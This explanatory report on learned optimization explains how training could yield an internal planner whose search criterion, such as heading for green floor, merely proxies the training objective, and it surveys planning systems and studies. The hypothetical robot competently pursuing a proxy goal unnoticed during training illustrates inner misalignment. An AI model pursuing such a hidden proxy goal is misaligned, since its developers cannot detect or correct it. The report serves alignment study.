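# Why training in unpredictable environments may produce an internal planner, and why that planner's search criterion is only a proxy for the training objective

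## Background: the training objective, the trained model and a planner inside it

Machine learning produces a computer program without anyone writing out its rules. Developers choose a model, today usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. They also choose a measure of how well the model does. A training procedure then changes the parameters a little at a time to improve that measure. The resulting program does well on the training tasks, though its developers may know little about how.

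A network trained on tasks that vary too much to memorize might learn to plan, comparing possible courses of action each time it runs and taking the one that ranks highest. Its developers would not have written the standard it uses to rank them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examined this possibility in detail and introduced much of the vocabulary AI safety researchers use to discuss it. The paper's concern was that a network could become very good at planning while its standard differed from the one its developers trained it on.

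### How training shapes a policy

In the simplest kind of training, developers have a set of examples with known answers. The training procedure tunes the model's parameters to minimize a cost function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from those answers (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). For a robot, there is often no list of right answers, so developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and a reward signal scores what happens. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual reason for this choice, that robot controllers are notoriously hard to design by hand.

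What training adjusts in this setting is a policy, a function that takes what the model observes and returns a probability for each action open to it. The parameters, written together as θ, fix the policy. The quantity to raise is the expected return J(θ), the total reward that the policy collects on average. A beginner's tutorial, *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026), gives the basic update, known as gradient ascent:

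θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

The gradient ∇J(θ) has one entry for each parameter, and each entry measures how fast the expected return rises as that parameter increases. The learning rate α sets the size of the step.

For any complicated task, the exact gradient cannot feasibly be computed, so practical methods estimate it from trial runs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes an early one, REINFORCE, which runs the current policy for an episode, adds up the reward, and then changes the parameters to make actions that lead to high returns more probable and actions that lead to low returns less probable. The return enters this calculation only as a weight on the actions taken, so the weight is the same whether the network picked an action by a stored rule or by comparing six alternatives.

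The base objective is whatever measure training increases. In reinforcement learning, it is the expected return. When training minimizes a loss, it is the negative of that loss.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a company trains a robot to carry parcels through a warehouse to a loading bay. The developers give a reward of 1 for each parcel that reaches the bay undamaged and 0 for everything else, so the base objective is the expected number of undamaged deliveries per shift. Pallets left overnight block different aisles every morning, and each morning's layout is one instance of the task. By coincidence, the loading bay's floor is the only green thing in every training warehouse.

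Two quite different programs could do well here. One consists of heuristics, which are stored rules that map a situation directly to a response. For example, it might turn left at the end of the fourth aisle, or back up and try the next aisle if a pallet is in the way there. The other checks which aisles are open that morning, compares several routes and follows the best. The two might make nearly the same number of deliveries on the training mornings.

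### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through a space of options (such as outputs, plans or strategies) for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent, the minimizing counterpart of the update above, meets this definition because it searches for parameter settings with a lower loss. So does the route-planning program in a satnav. A system whose behaviour happens to maximize something is not an optimizer in this sense unless it runs such a search internally.

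"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search and contains no objective. The cap's designer did the searching, looking through possible shapes and materials for one that would hold water. The cap therefore has a purpose, which comes from the process that selected it, but no goal of its own. The same is true of most image classifiers. Training selected them for low error, but they turn pixels into labels without searching for anything.

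The bottle cap example first appeared in the literature in 2018, in Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan used it against an alternative definition, under which a system optimizes for a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. A bottle cap meets this definition. Filan admitted that the case was not decisive, because the definition could also require that "optimizer" be the simplest description of the system, and "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a cap. His second example is his own liver. It is complicated, and without it he would earn nothing, but it would be strange to conclude that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. He later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the definition also excludes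 some real optimizers.

Some work still defines optimizers by their effects. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats an optimizer as a mathematical map that takes a target function, an amount of optimizing power and a prior probability distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. This definition is useful for studying what happens to the world when something optimizes strongly for an imperfect target, but less useful for predicting what training will produce. Hubinger said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that two networks can behave identically throughout training, one using search and the other using heuristics, and still behave differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on factors such as how simple each is to encode, and nobody can estimate that for a mechanism described only by its effects.

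This seems like a good reason to look inside the model, though the choice has a drawback, which the people who made it acknowledge.

 

Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish whether a given model is an optimizer, because no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists and researchers can read little of what happens inside a network. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that to the best of his knowledge nobody had developed a definition that avoids his counterexamples and also lets researchers check whether a system is an optimizer by inspecting its mechanism.

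### The learned planner and its search criterion

This report concerns networks in which training itself produced a search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they call the measure by which it ranks its options the mesa-objective. Plainer names are learned planner and search criterion. The prefix "mesa" is derived from Greek and meant as the opposite of "meta", because the optimization happens one level below the training procedure. Developers can also build search into a system on purpose, as DeepMind did with its Go-playing program, AlphaGo. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) counts AlphaGo as only roughly a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote part of its machinery and also its objective, which is to win at Go.

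*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes the learned planner as the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm. It warns against picturing a small agent inside the network with plans of its own, although the term suggests one. That picture persists in *Against Coercion* (2026), which describes a mesa-optimizer as an "algorithmic subsystem".

A learned planner doesn't have to plan everything it does. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* argues that searching over every output in a rich environment would take far too much computation, so a realistic system would use search for part of its work and heuristics for the rest. The warehouse robot might compare routes but grip parcels by reflex. If so, "is this network a planner?" has no clear yes-or-no answer, and it is more useful to ask how much of its behaviour comes from search and what it searches over.

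A search criterion also differs from the objective that an observer would infer from a system's behavior. An observer can infer an objective for any object, even if it is only the trivial one of doing whatever the object does. For example, a bottle cap perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The search criterion is the measure that the system uses in its computation, so a system without search has none.

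### Three objectives and two gaps

That leaves three things that the word "goal" tends to run together.

| | Where it resides | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | In the minds of the designers | Orders leave on time and intact, without trouble for the staff |
| Base objective | In the training set-up | Expected number of undamaged parcels at the bay per shift |
| Search criterion | In the parameters of the trained network, if it plans at all | Unknown: perhaps undamaged parcels at the bay, perhaps undamaged parcels on green floor |

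The intended goal and the base objective can differ because the designers wrote down the wrong measure. If a robot gets a reward of 1 per parcel, a small box is worth as much as a heavy crate, so the robot could raise its count by leaving the crates until last, which would delay the orders that contain them. Outer alignment is the problem of closing this gap.

Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the search criterion. This gap can remain even if the reward is flawless. On every training morning, "undamaged parcels at the bay" and "undamaged parcels on green floor" rank the robot's plans identically, so no one can tell from the delivery count which of them the network uses. Hubinger gives a similar example on AXRP, in which developers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere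 in the middle. A model that still solves mazes well may head for the exit or for the arrow. The green floor and the green arrow are both proxies, meaning that they coincide with the base objective in training but are not the same thing.

Hubinger and colleagues express the relation in two lines. Write B for the base objective, S for the search criterion and π(θ) for the policy of a network with parameters θ. On the simplifying assumption that the planner finds the best policy by its own criterion,

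training selects the θ that maximizes E[B(π(θ))],

where π(θ) is the policy π that maximizes E[S(π; θ)].

E stands for the expected value. Training affects the criterion S only through the policy that S produces, because S does not appear in the first line. Two criteria that produce the same policy therefore get the same score. Once training ends, the base objective B plays no further part in what the robot does, since it does not appear in the second line. The robot ranks that morning's routes by whatever S training produced.

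Closing one gap does not narrow the other. A robot whose search criterion exactly matched the parcel count would still leave the crates until last, and might do so more consistently than a robot that relied on heuristics.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "inner misalignment" differently from Hubinger and colleagues. It applies the term to the gap between the best possible solution and the model that training actually produces, which arises from limits on the model, the data and the computation. Every trained network has some of this gap, including one that never searches. The inner gap that Hubinger and colleagues describe exists only in a network with a search criterion, because it is a mismatch between that criterion and the training objective.

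### The argument in six steps

With these terms in place, the case for expecting a planner with a proxy for its criterion runs as follows.

1. A neural network can hold a planner, that is, machinery that generates possible plans, predicts their results and ranks them by a search criterion.
2. Where instances differ in ways that nobody can foresee, a plan worked out at run time, when the model is in use, can do better than a response stored in advance.
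3. Training has limited capacity to tune responses. As instances multiply, it gains more by producing one planner than by spreading that capacity over every case.
4. Training can actually arrive at such a planner through small changes to the parameters, most of which improve the base objective along the way.
5. Training scores behaviour and never sets the search criterion directly. Many criteria yield good behaviour on the training instances, and the one that the network ends up with is likely to be a proxy.
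6. When conditions later change so that the proxy and the base objective part, the planner keeps its skill and applies it to the proxy.

Steps 1 to 4 concern whether a planner appears, and steps 5 and 6 concern what it plans toward. A robot that relies on heuristics can also fail on a grey floor, but it might stall or drive into a wall, and someone would come and fetch it. A robot whose planner uses the green-floor criterion would find a clear route through aisles it had never encountered and deliver every parcel intact to the wrong place.

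Nothing in the list is specific to robots or reinforcement learning. Hanada notes that the same could happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word of text.

Researchers differ in how confident they are in the argument. Hubinger and colleagues presented theoretical considerations rather than examples, described the conditions that lead to learned planners as very poorly understood, and called their work "still only speculative". They allowed that such planners might turn out to be very unlikely in advanced systems, in which case the inner gap would not be a concern. Hanada is similarly cautious, saying that planning can be advantageous for a model that faces varied inputs and that nothing guarantees the planner's objective matches the cost function. *Institutional AI* (2026), citing the same line of work, goes further and lists three pressures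 that make learned optimizers "likely in capable systems". This stronger claim needs much more support, because a misdirected planner is likely only if the probabilities of all six steps, each given the ones before it, have a large product. Showing that such a planner is possible only requires each step to be possible given the earlier ones.

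## How a learned planner generates and scores plans

The argument starts with the claim that a neural network can contain a planner. The planners that engineers have built deliberately are the best guide to what a learned one might contain. Many of them follow the same short loop, several parts of which are neural networks.

### The planning loop

Suppose the warehouse robot plans its route. For each move, it would do roughly the following:

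1. Estimate the present state from its sensor readings: where it is, which aisles are open, whether it is holding a parcel.
2. Propose a number of plans, each a short sequence of moves.
3. Run each plan through a world model, the part of the system that predicts what follows from an action.
4. Score each plan on its predicted results.
5. Make the first move of the best plan.
6. Observe what happened and start again from the first step.

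*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) describes TD-MPC, a system that runs this loop to control simulated robots. An encoder turns each observation into a latent state, a list of numbers that represents the situation inside the network. The planner draws random sequences of actions and adds some from a learned policy, which serves as the heuristics. It scores them all, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch from around their weighted average. After several rounds, most of the candidates are fairly good. The planner can't try every plan, because a single action for the simulated dog in the paper's tests consists of up to 38 numbers, each of which can take any value in a range.

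The policy's suggestions get no special treatment. If one scores badly, the planner drops it.

### Replanning at every move

The robot works out five moves but makes only one before planning again, because the world model is never perfect and the warehouse may change while the robot is driving through it. If someone parks a trolley in the aisle after the robot has set off, the next round of planning starts from a state that includes the trolley. Replanning also keeps small prediction errors from piling up over the journey.

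Control engineers call this model predictive control. A single plan cannot respond to anything that happens after it starts. *Deep Model Predictive Optimization* (Sacks, Rana and colleagues, 2023) explains that the repeated procedure still responds to events, because the controller updates its plan from the current state every time.

They tested this on a small quadrotor that had to follow zig-zag paths too sharp for it to track exactly. Their controller replanned 50 times a second and had learned part of the procedure for improving its plans. It did 19% better than a policy trained by reinforcement learning to turn observations directly into commands. They then attached a cardboard plate to the quadrotor to increase its drag and flew it in turbulent wind. Without further training, their controller matched a conventional replanning controller and beat the trained policy by 14%. Replanning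 therefore coped with a new disturbance, but its lead over the trained policy was no larger than before, so these figures don't show that its advantage grows as conditions become less predictable.

Replanning also limits how far ahead the controller can look, because it has to finish each plan before the next move is due. To save time, it usually starts from the previous plan, shifted along by one move. After a large jolt, starting from the old plan can pull the search towards a poor solution.

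### The scoring formula

A short plan often ends before anything worth having has happened. If the robot is twelve moves from the loading bay and looks five moves ahead, it will predict a reward of zero for every plan. It needs some estimate of what comes afterwards. TD-MPC and its relatives therefore choose the actions a₀, a₁, …, a_(H−1) that maximize

r̂(z₀, a₀) + γ r̂(z₁, a₁) + … + γ^(H−1) r̂(z_(H−1), a_(H−1)) + γ^H V̂(z_H)

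The symbols have the following meanings:

- H is the horizon, the number of moves in a plan.
- z₀ is the estimated present state, and z₁, z₂ and so on are the states that the world model predicts after one move, two moves and so on.
- r̂(z, a) is the predicted reward for taking action a in state z. The hat marks it as a prediction.
- γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, delaying a reward by one move reduces its worth by a tenth.
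- V̂(z_H) is the value estimate, a learned guess of the total discounted reward that will follow from the state in which the plan ends.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) gives the formula in this form for TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) ran the system on 104 simulated control tasks with the same settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of the mid-2020s that plan with a learned model for continuous control, but considers robustness and reliable deployment unsolved.

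The last term of the formula, the value estimate, matters a great deal. In *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), a simulated humanoid had to get up from the floor. With a short horizon and no value estimate, the planner could quickly get it to sit up but could not find the actions that would take it from sitting to standing. When the researchers added a learned value estimate and a method for exploring, the humanoid stood up consistently.

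### Predicted reward and value are both learned guesses

The planner compares routes before the robot moves and the parcel arrives, so there is no actual reward to use yet. It scores the routes with r̂ and V̂ instead, which are estimates the network computes from its parameters.

TD-MPC's training procedure fits r̂ to the rewards the robot received on earlier runs. Fitting V̂ is harder, because the total future reward from a state takes a long time to come in. The procedure instead fits V̂ to the reward received on one step plus the discounted value estimate for the next state, so V̂ is trained partly on its own estimates. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, point out that under this rule, a reward several steps later can affect an early estimate only through a series of updates. A bad estimate also changes which plan ranks highest, and therefore what the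 robot does and what data it collects for the next round of training.

To address this, they train several value estimators and lower a plan's score when the estimators disagree about the value of its final state. Together with two other changes to training, this raised the average return from 98 to 387 on a difficult balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 255 on the balancing task, and on some other tasks the new system did worse than the one it modified. Unreliable value estimates seem able to seriously hurt performance on certain tasks, though the gains come from all three changes together.

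### A mistaken estimate and a different criterion

A planner can choose badly because it estimates the right quantity inaccurately or because it ranks plans by a different quantity. These two errors can produce similar behavior.

Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the planning horizon is five moves. The robot earns a reward of 1 when it sets a parcel down at the bay, so a state d moves from the bay is worth 0.9^d. It has two routes, and neither reaches the bay within five moves. Every predicted reward is therefore zero, and each route's score is 0.9^5 times the value estimate for the state where it ends. Route B ends at a spot that seems to be two moves from the bay, but a wall blocks the way and going round it takes nine moves.

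| | Moves left, by the value estimate | Score | Moves really left | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 3 | 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43 | 3 | 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43 |
| Route B | 2 | 0.9^7 ≈ 0.48 | 9 | 0.9^14 ≈ 0.23 |

The planner picks B, which is worth only about half as much as A. Its score estimates the right quantity, discounted deliveries, but the estimate is wrong because V̂ does not account for the wall.

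Replanning when the robot reaches the wall won't necessarily correct this. Suppose the world model correctly predicts that the robot can't pass, and V̂ is correct everywhere except at this spot, which it still rates as two moves from the bay. Waiting there for five moves scores 0.9^7, or about 0.48, while taking the nine-move detour scores 0.9^9, or about 0.39. The robot would wait, then wait again on the next round. With a horizon of eight moves, it would leave, because waiting for eight moves scores only 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

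The longer horizon helps because it puts more weight on predicted rewards and less on the value estimate. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* limits how far a planner can fall short of the best possible expected return. If the value estimate is never off by more than ε, the shortfall is at most 2γε/(1 − γ) for a planner that looks one move ahead and 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ^H) for one that looks H moves ahead. With a discount of 0.9, the limits are 18ε for one move and about 2.9ε for five. These worst-case limits don't rule out the robot getting stuck at the wall, because the estimate there is off by about 0.42. That makes the five-move limit about 1.2, which is more than the whole reward for a delivery.

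Suppose that r̂ predicts a reward of 1 for setting a parcel down on green floor, and that V̂ accurately estimates future rewards of that kind. In a new warehouse with a grey bay and a green mat by the canteen, the robot takes its parcels to the mat. The planner has made no error as measured by r̂ and V̂. A longer horizon or a better world model would only get the parcels to the mat sooner. The limits above don't apply, because they assume that the planner uses the true rewards within its horizon, as well as an accurate world model.

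Letting the planner look further ahead with a better world model could show which fault is present. Deliveries should go up if the value estimate was mistaken, but not if r̂ itself rewards the wrong thing.

This distinction is not always so clear. A robot's r̂ might correctly predict reward only at the bay, while its V̂ is high near green floor because the bay was green in every training warehouse. With a long horizon, r̂ can outweigh V̂. If the horizon is too short to reach the bay, V̂ alone determines which plan scores highest, and the robot heads for the mat just as it would with a green-floor criterion. In a system like TD-MPC, the developers know which quantity they fitted each part to, but anyone studying a planner that arose inside a network would have to work out what its scores estimated.

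### AlphaZero, MuZero and TreeQN

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, plays chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi. It plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The search mostly explores moves that have scored well so far or that a learned policy rates highly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) lists three things that AlphaZero takes from the rules during its search: which position follows a move, which moves are legal, and when the game is over. When the search reaches the end of a game, the rules also supply the result, which replaces the value estimate. Unlike a warehouse robot, AlphaZero can therefore rank moves in a simple endgame by their real outcomes.

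The same paper introduced MuZero, whose search doesn't use the game's rules. One learned function turns the observations into a hidden state, a second predicts the next hidden state and the reward for a move, and a third predicts the value and suggests moves. Training fits only these predictions of reward, value and moves, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board. The search also gets no signal when a game ends, so it sometimes continues after one side has won. Even so, MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games, and its average score on 57 Atari video games was higher than that of any earlier program.

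*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's learned model predicts rewards less accurately the further a course of action departs from the ones MuZero took while collecting its training data. This limits how much planning can improve on what the system already does. The learned policy reduces the problem by steering the search towards moves for which the model is more accurate.

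Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero on five games and found that its predictions became less accurate the further ahead it looked. In Go, averaging the value over many predicted positions cancelled much of the error, since some estimates were too high and others too low. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku (five in a row). In two of the Atari games, Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell when the search reached thousands of simulated continuations. They suggest that accumulated errors may have caused this. This complicates the test for a wrong criterion, because a poor world model can also make more planning unhelpful or harmful, even when the criterion is fine.

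AlphaZero and MuZero run their search in ordinary code that repeatedly calls a neural network. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) introduced TreeQN, which builds the search tree into the network. TreeQN is a modified DQN, a standard type of network that estimates the value of each available action from an observation. It first encodes the observation. It then applies a learned transition function for every possible action, and repeats this on each resulting state down to a fixed depth. Finally, it combines the predicted rewards and values along the branches into one estimate for each current action. Gradients can pass through the whole calculation, so training adjusts all the learned parts together.

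On a box-pushing puzzle, TreeQN did clearly better than the DQN, and it did better with trees two or three moves deep than with trees one move deep. It also beat the DQN on average in eight of nine Atari games, although depth made less difference there.

When Farquhar and colleagues inspected TreeQN's trees, they found that the agent often did not follow the highest-scoring branches. The tree helped estimate action values, but not always in the way its designers intended. Adding a training term to make the predicted states match the states that actually followed did not help. A similar term for predicted rewards did, so they kept it. TreeQN's designers gave it the architecture of a planner, and it is still unclear how far its branches represent plans.

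### What a network would have to learn for itself

The three systems leave different amounts for training to supply.

| Part of the planner | AlphaZero | MuZero | TreeQN | Nothing built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the present state | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Proposing plans | Written search, learned suggestions | Written search, learned suggestions | Written: every sequence to a fixed depth | Learned |
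| World model | Rules of the game | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Reward within the plan | Rules of the game | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Value estimate | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Comparing plans and choosing | Written | Written | Written | Learned |

MuZero and TreeQN show that training can produce a usable world model and both parts of the score. They are weaker evidence about the second and last rows, because in every case people wrote the procedure that generates and compares the alternatives. A network without a built-in planning procedure would have to learn to represent several possible futures without mixing them up, score each one, and use the best score to choose its action.

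A learned planner would also have to apply its world model repeatedly. TreeQN uses the same transition parameters at every depth of the tree. An ordinary network that passes information through its layers only once doesn't reuse parameters this way, so it would probably need a separate copy of the world model for each move it looks ahead. A recurrent network, which feeds its output back in and reuses the same parameters, could use a single copy.

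Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN an optimizer by design and suggest that a flexible enough DQN could learn a similar algorithm. They also cite experiments in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms. This makes it plausible that a network could learn a complete planner, which is all the first step requires.

A network with the capacity for a planner may not gain much from one. Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search to a single simulation, so that the learned policy alone chose each move, and it still played Atari games well. They think the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. But a study by He and colleagues found that planning did substantially better than the policy alone throughout training on two simple control tasks and Breakout. The benefit of planning at run time seems to depend on the task, particularly on how often it presents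 situations that the policy's stored responses don't cover.

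## Which kinds of unpredictability favour planning at run time

The second step of the argument is that a plan worked out at run time can beat a stored response when nobody can foresee the specific cases. Unpredictability alone does not give planning this advantage. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues note that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, even though nobody knows in advance which squares the opponent will take. The advantage also depends on whether and when the missing information becomes available.

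A warehouse could be unpredictable in three ways:

- Unforeseen layouts: each morning's layout is one that the developers could not have predicted, but the robot can see it before setting off.
- Lasting randomness: people and trolleys move about all day, so even a robot that sees the whole building can't tell whether an aisle will be clear in a minute's time.
- Changed rules: the warehouse starts to work differently. Management makes some aisles one-way, or a new floor coating makes the robot skid.

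The argument for a planner depends on unforeseen layouts. Lasting randomness can weaken that argument, and changed rules require the robot to learn at run time as well as plan. The boundaries between these kinds of unpredictability depend partly on what the robot can observe. If it can read a one-way sign, and training included such signs, a new one-way rule is part of that morning's layout.

### A million layouts and one search

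Suppose the warehouse has twenty aisles, each either open or blocked. A robot that stored one route for each possible layout would need 2^20 = 1,048,576 routes. A thousand training mornings cover at most 0.1% of the layouts, so if all layouts are equally likely, the robot meets one it has never seen almost every working morning.

A single path search handles every layout. It starts from the robot's position and finds the junctions one open aisle away, then those two open aisles away, and so on until it reaches the loading bay. It checks each aisle at most once from each end, so it needs at most 40 checks. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that in diverse environments, finding a good policy takes a great deal of computation before the instance is known and much less afterwards. They suggest that this is why search does so well at chess and Go, and they formalise the trade-off between work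 done in training and work done at run time.

The figure of a million can be misleading, because some layouts may be much more common than others. If each aisle has a 5% chance of being blocked, only 211 layouts have two or fewer blocked aisles, and these occur on about 92% of mornings. A robot could store a route for each of these 211 layouts and call for help on the other mornings.

The same rule may also solve many layouts. If the aisles run side by side and each leads straight to the bay, "take the nearest open aisle" works for every layout with at least one open aisle. Searching helps the robot only if the best route depends on how the aisles combine, for example if one aisle is worth entering only when two others beyond it are open. Varied layouts might also affect which search criterion a planner acquires, but that is separate from whether planning helps.

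### Simulated prey in different habitats

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) compared planning with habit in a simulated chase. The prey had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 cells to reach safety. The predator was about 1.5 times as fast as the prey on average, and it pursued the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random.

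Some of the prey planned by simulating up to 5,000 future states before each move, and they planned again once both animals had moved. The others followed habits. They chose a route from those that had previously brought planning prey to safety, favouring the ones that had worked best, and kept to it whatever the predator did.

In open grids, habit did about as well as planning, because nearly all the successful routes were alike and kept to the edge. Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles, generating 20 random grids at each of ten levels of clutter. Planning clearly beat habit at middling levels, where open ground and cover alternate as they do in a savanna. There, the best route depended on what the predator did, and prey that planned used obstacles to hide from it and mislead it. Planning had no significant advantage in sparse or dense grids, where successful routes were again much alike.

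Another experiment limited how far the prey could see, using the grids with the most varied successful routes. Planning prey that could see at most five cells ahead survived about as often as habit-following prey with unrestricted sight. They still had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour, but planning helped them much less because they often didn't know where the predator was.

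These results probably overstate the advantage of planning over heuristics, because the habit-following prey could not react at all. A heuristic can use current information, as in "if the predator is on the left, get behind the obstacle on the right". Some of the planners' lead may therefore have come from watching the predator rather than from simulating the future.

Mugan and MacIver also tested prey that followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when entering or crossing well-connected ones. These prey survived about as often as prey that planned all the time, which suggests that planning was useful only in some places.

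### When steps fail at random

Now suppose the robot has seen the morning's layout and chosen a 20-step route, but people keep moving things. If each step remains valid with probability p, independently of the others, the whole route remains valid with probability p^20. This is about 0.82 when p is 0.99, and about 0.01 when p is 0.8.

Replanning can recover much of the loss. If a failed step uses up one move and leaves the robot where it was, and the robot then replans, it needs 20/p moves on average to make 20 steps of progress, where p is the chance that each step succeeds.

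| Chance that a step stays valid | 5-step plan survives | 20-step plan survives | Average moves with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 20.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 21.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 25 |

At p = 0.8, a fixed plan almost never works, but a robot that replans arrives only five moves late on average. A reactive rule that picks the same moves from the current situation would also average 25 moves, with less computation. Looking further ahead helps only if it changes the robot's next move, so a planner has no advantage if the right move is always to take the nearest open aisle towards the bay.

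Replanning can't undo an irreversible mistake, such as entering an aisle that someone then closes off at both ends. Looking ahead remains valuable there, but randomness makes it take more computation. If each step can turn out in two ways, a single plan of 20 steps has 2^20 possible outcomes, the same million as before, but now the robot faces them at run time. It can reduce the computation by sampling some of the outcomes, as Mugan and MacIver's prey did with the possible positions of a hidden predator.

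### Learning when to plan and when to react

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, measured how this balance shifts with the environment. They used reinforcement learning to train a controller that repeatedly chooses between acting at once and stopping to plan. The controller plans by running a search with a short, medium or long horizon. It acts at once by using a reactive policy, a set of networks that map an observation directly to an action. These networks learned by copying a planner on half of the 20 tasks in each environment and were not trained on the other half.

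Each action takes one unit of time, and working out each step of a plan takes another half unit. The controller's only inputs are a measure of the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a short history of all three. The table gives the average total time per task, so lower is better.

| Environment | Controller chooses | Always reacts | Always plans, at the best of three horizons | Controller's choices that are reactive |
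|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The controller that could choose between planning and reacting was the fastest in all five environments, though only slightly faster than constant planning in two of them. When Labiosa and Hanna made every task familiar to the reactive policy, the controller stopped planning. It also planned less as they made planning take longer. In some unfamiliar situations it did better by reacting, because the time it saved more than made up for its worse moves.

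Randomness also had a large effect. Without noise, about 45% of the controller's choices were reactive. At the lowest noise level tested, a 10% chance of a random action in the grid environments, this rose to about 70%, while long plans fell from roughly 20% of choices to 5%. More noise reduced long planning further, but short and medium plans became slightly more common again. Half the tasks were still unfamiliar, and the reactive policy handled those badly.

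The controller carried out every plan to the end, so noise probably hurt planning more here than it would in a robot that replans at every move. However, the researchers gave the search an accurate world model, which favoured planning.

In a final experiment, Labiosa and Hanna kept training the reactive policy on the search's plans. In all three test environments, the controller ended up purely reactive. This makes sense for a small set of recurring tasks, because the policy can learn the answers. But a robot facing a million equally likely layouts could rarely reuse a stored plan.

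### When the rules change

A planner is only as good as its world model. If management makes half the aisles one-way and the robot can't read the signs, its model will still rate forbidden routes highly, and it will keep choosing them. Replanning won't help until the model is corrected. Quick adaptation is one of the main advantages of planning at run time, but *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes it conditional on an accurate model.

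The robot therefore has to learn the new rules while it works. Planning can help it apply one new fact to many decisions. Once its world model includes the fact that aisle 7 runs only northwards, the next search applies this to every route through it. A robot that relied on stored responses would have to correct each affected response separately.

Sacks and colleagues flew a quadrotor in turbulent wind with a cardboard plate attached, so it faced both changed rules and lasting randomness. Neither is the kind of unpredictability that most clearly favours planning, which may be why the replanning controller's lead over the trained policy did not grow.

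Experiments on rats show a similar contrast between planning and stored responses. Psychologists train hungry rats to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rats eat their fill, and test whether they still press. No food arrives during the test, so the rats can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. Moderately trained rats press much less, as if they were taking the consequences into account. After long training, rats keep pressing, but those that learned two different actions for two different foods still respond to the change.

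Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this with a model in which the brain estimates an action's value both by searching through its predicted consequences and by looking up a stored value. It then uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Search makes better use of limited experience, because a new observation immediately affects the estimates for all the actions that lead to it. Stored values change more slowly, through repeated updates like those that train TD-MPC's value estimate. But each step of search adds some error, which a lookup avoids.

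In the simulations, search therefore dominated early in training, and stored values came to control the lever press after enough practice on the simple task. When there were two actions and two foods, the simulated animal had less experience of each, and search stayed in control. The rats showed the same pattern.

Daw and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean ignorance about how likely a reward is, not randomness in whether it arrives. An animal that knows a reward comes exactly half the time is not uncertain in this sense. This distinction helps to explain why they predicted that unexpected changes to a task should favour search, since such changes leave less relevant experience to learn from, but noted that stored values have a relative advantage when a state can lead at random to any of several others.

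### How much change makes planning worthwhile

A task can be random and change over time and still give no reason to plan. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found this in the two-step task, a standard test of planning and habit in people. In their version, the player picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, and that alien may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of handing over treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

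A player acting from habit tends to pick a spaceship again if the last trip with it earned a reward. A planner considers where the spaceship usually goes, so if the reward came after a rare flight to the other planet, the planner is more likely to switch spaceships.

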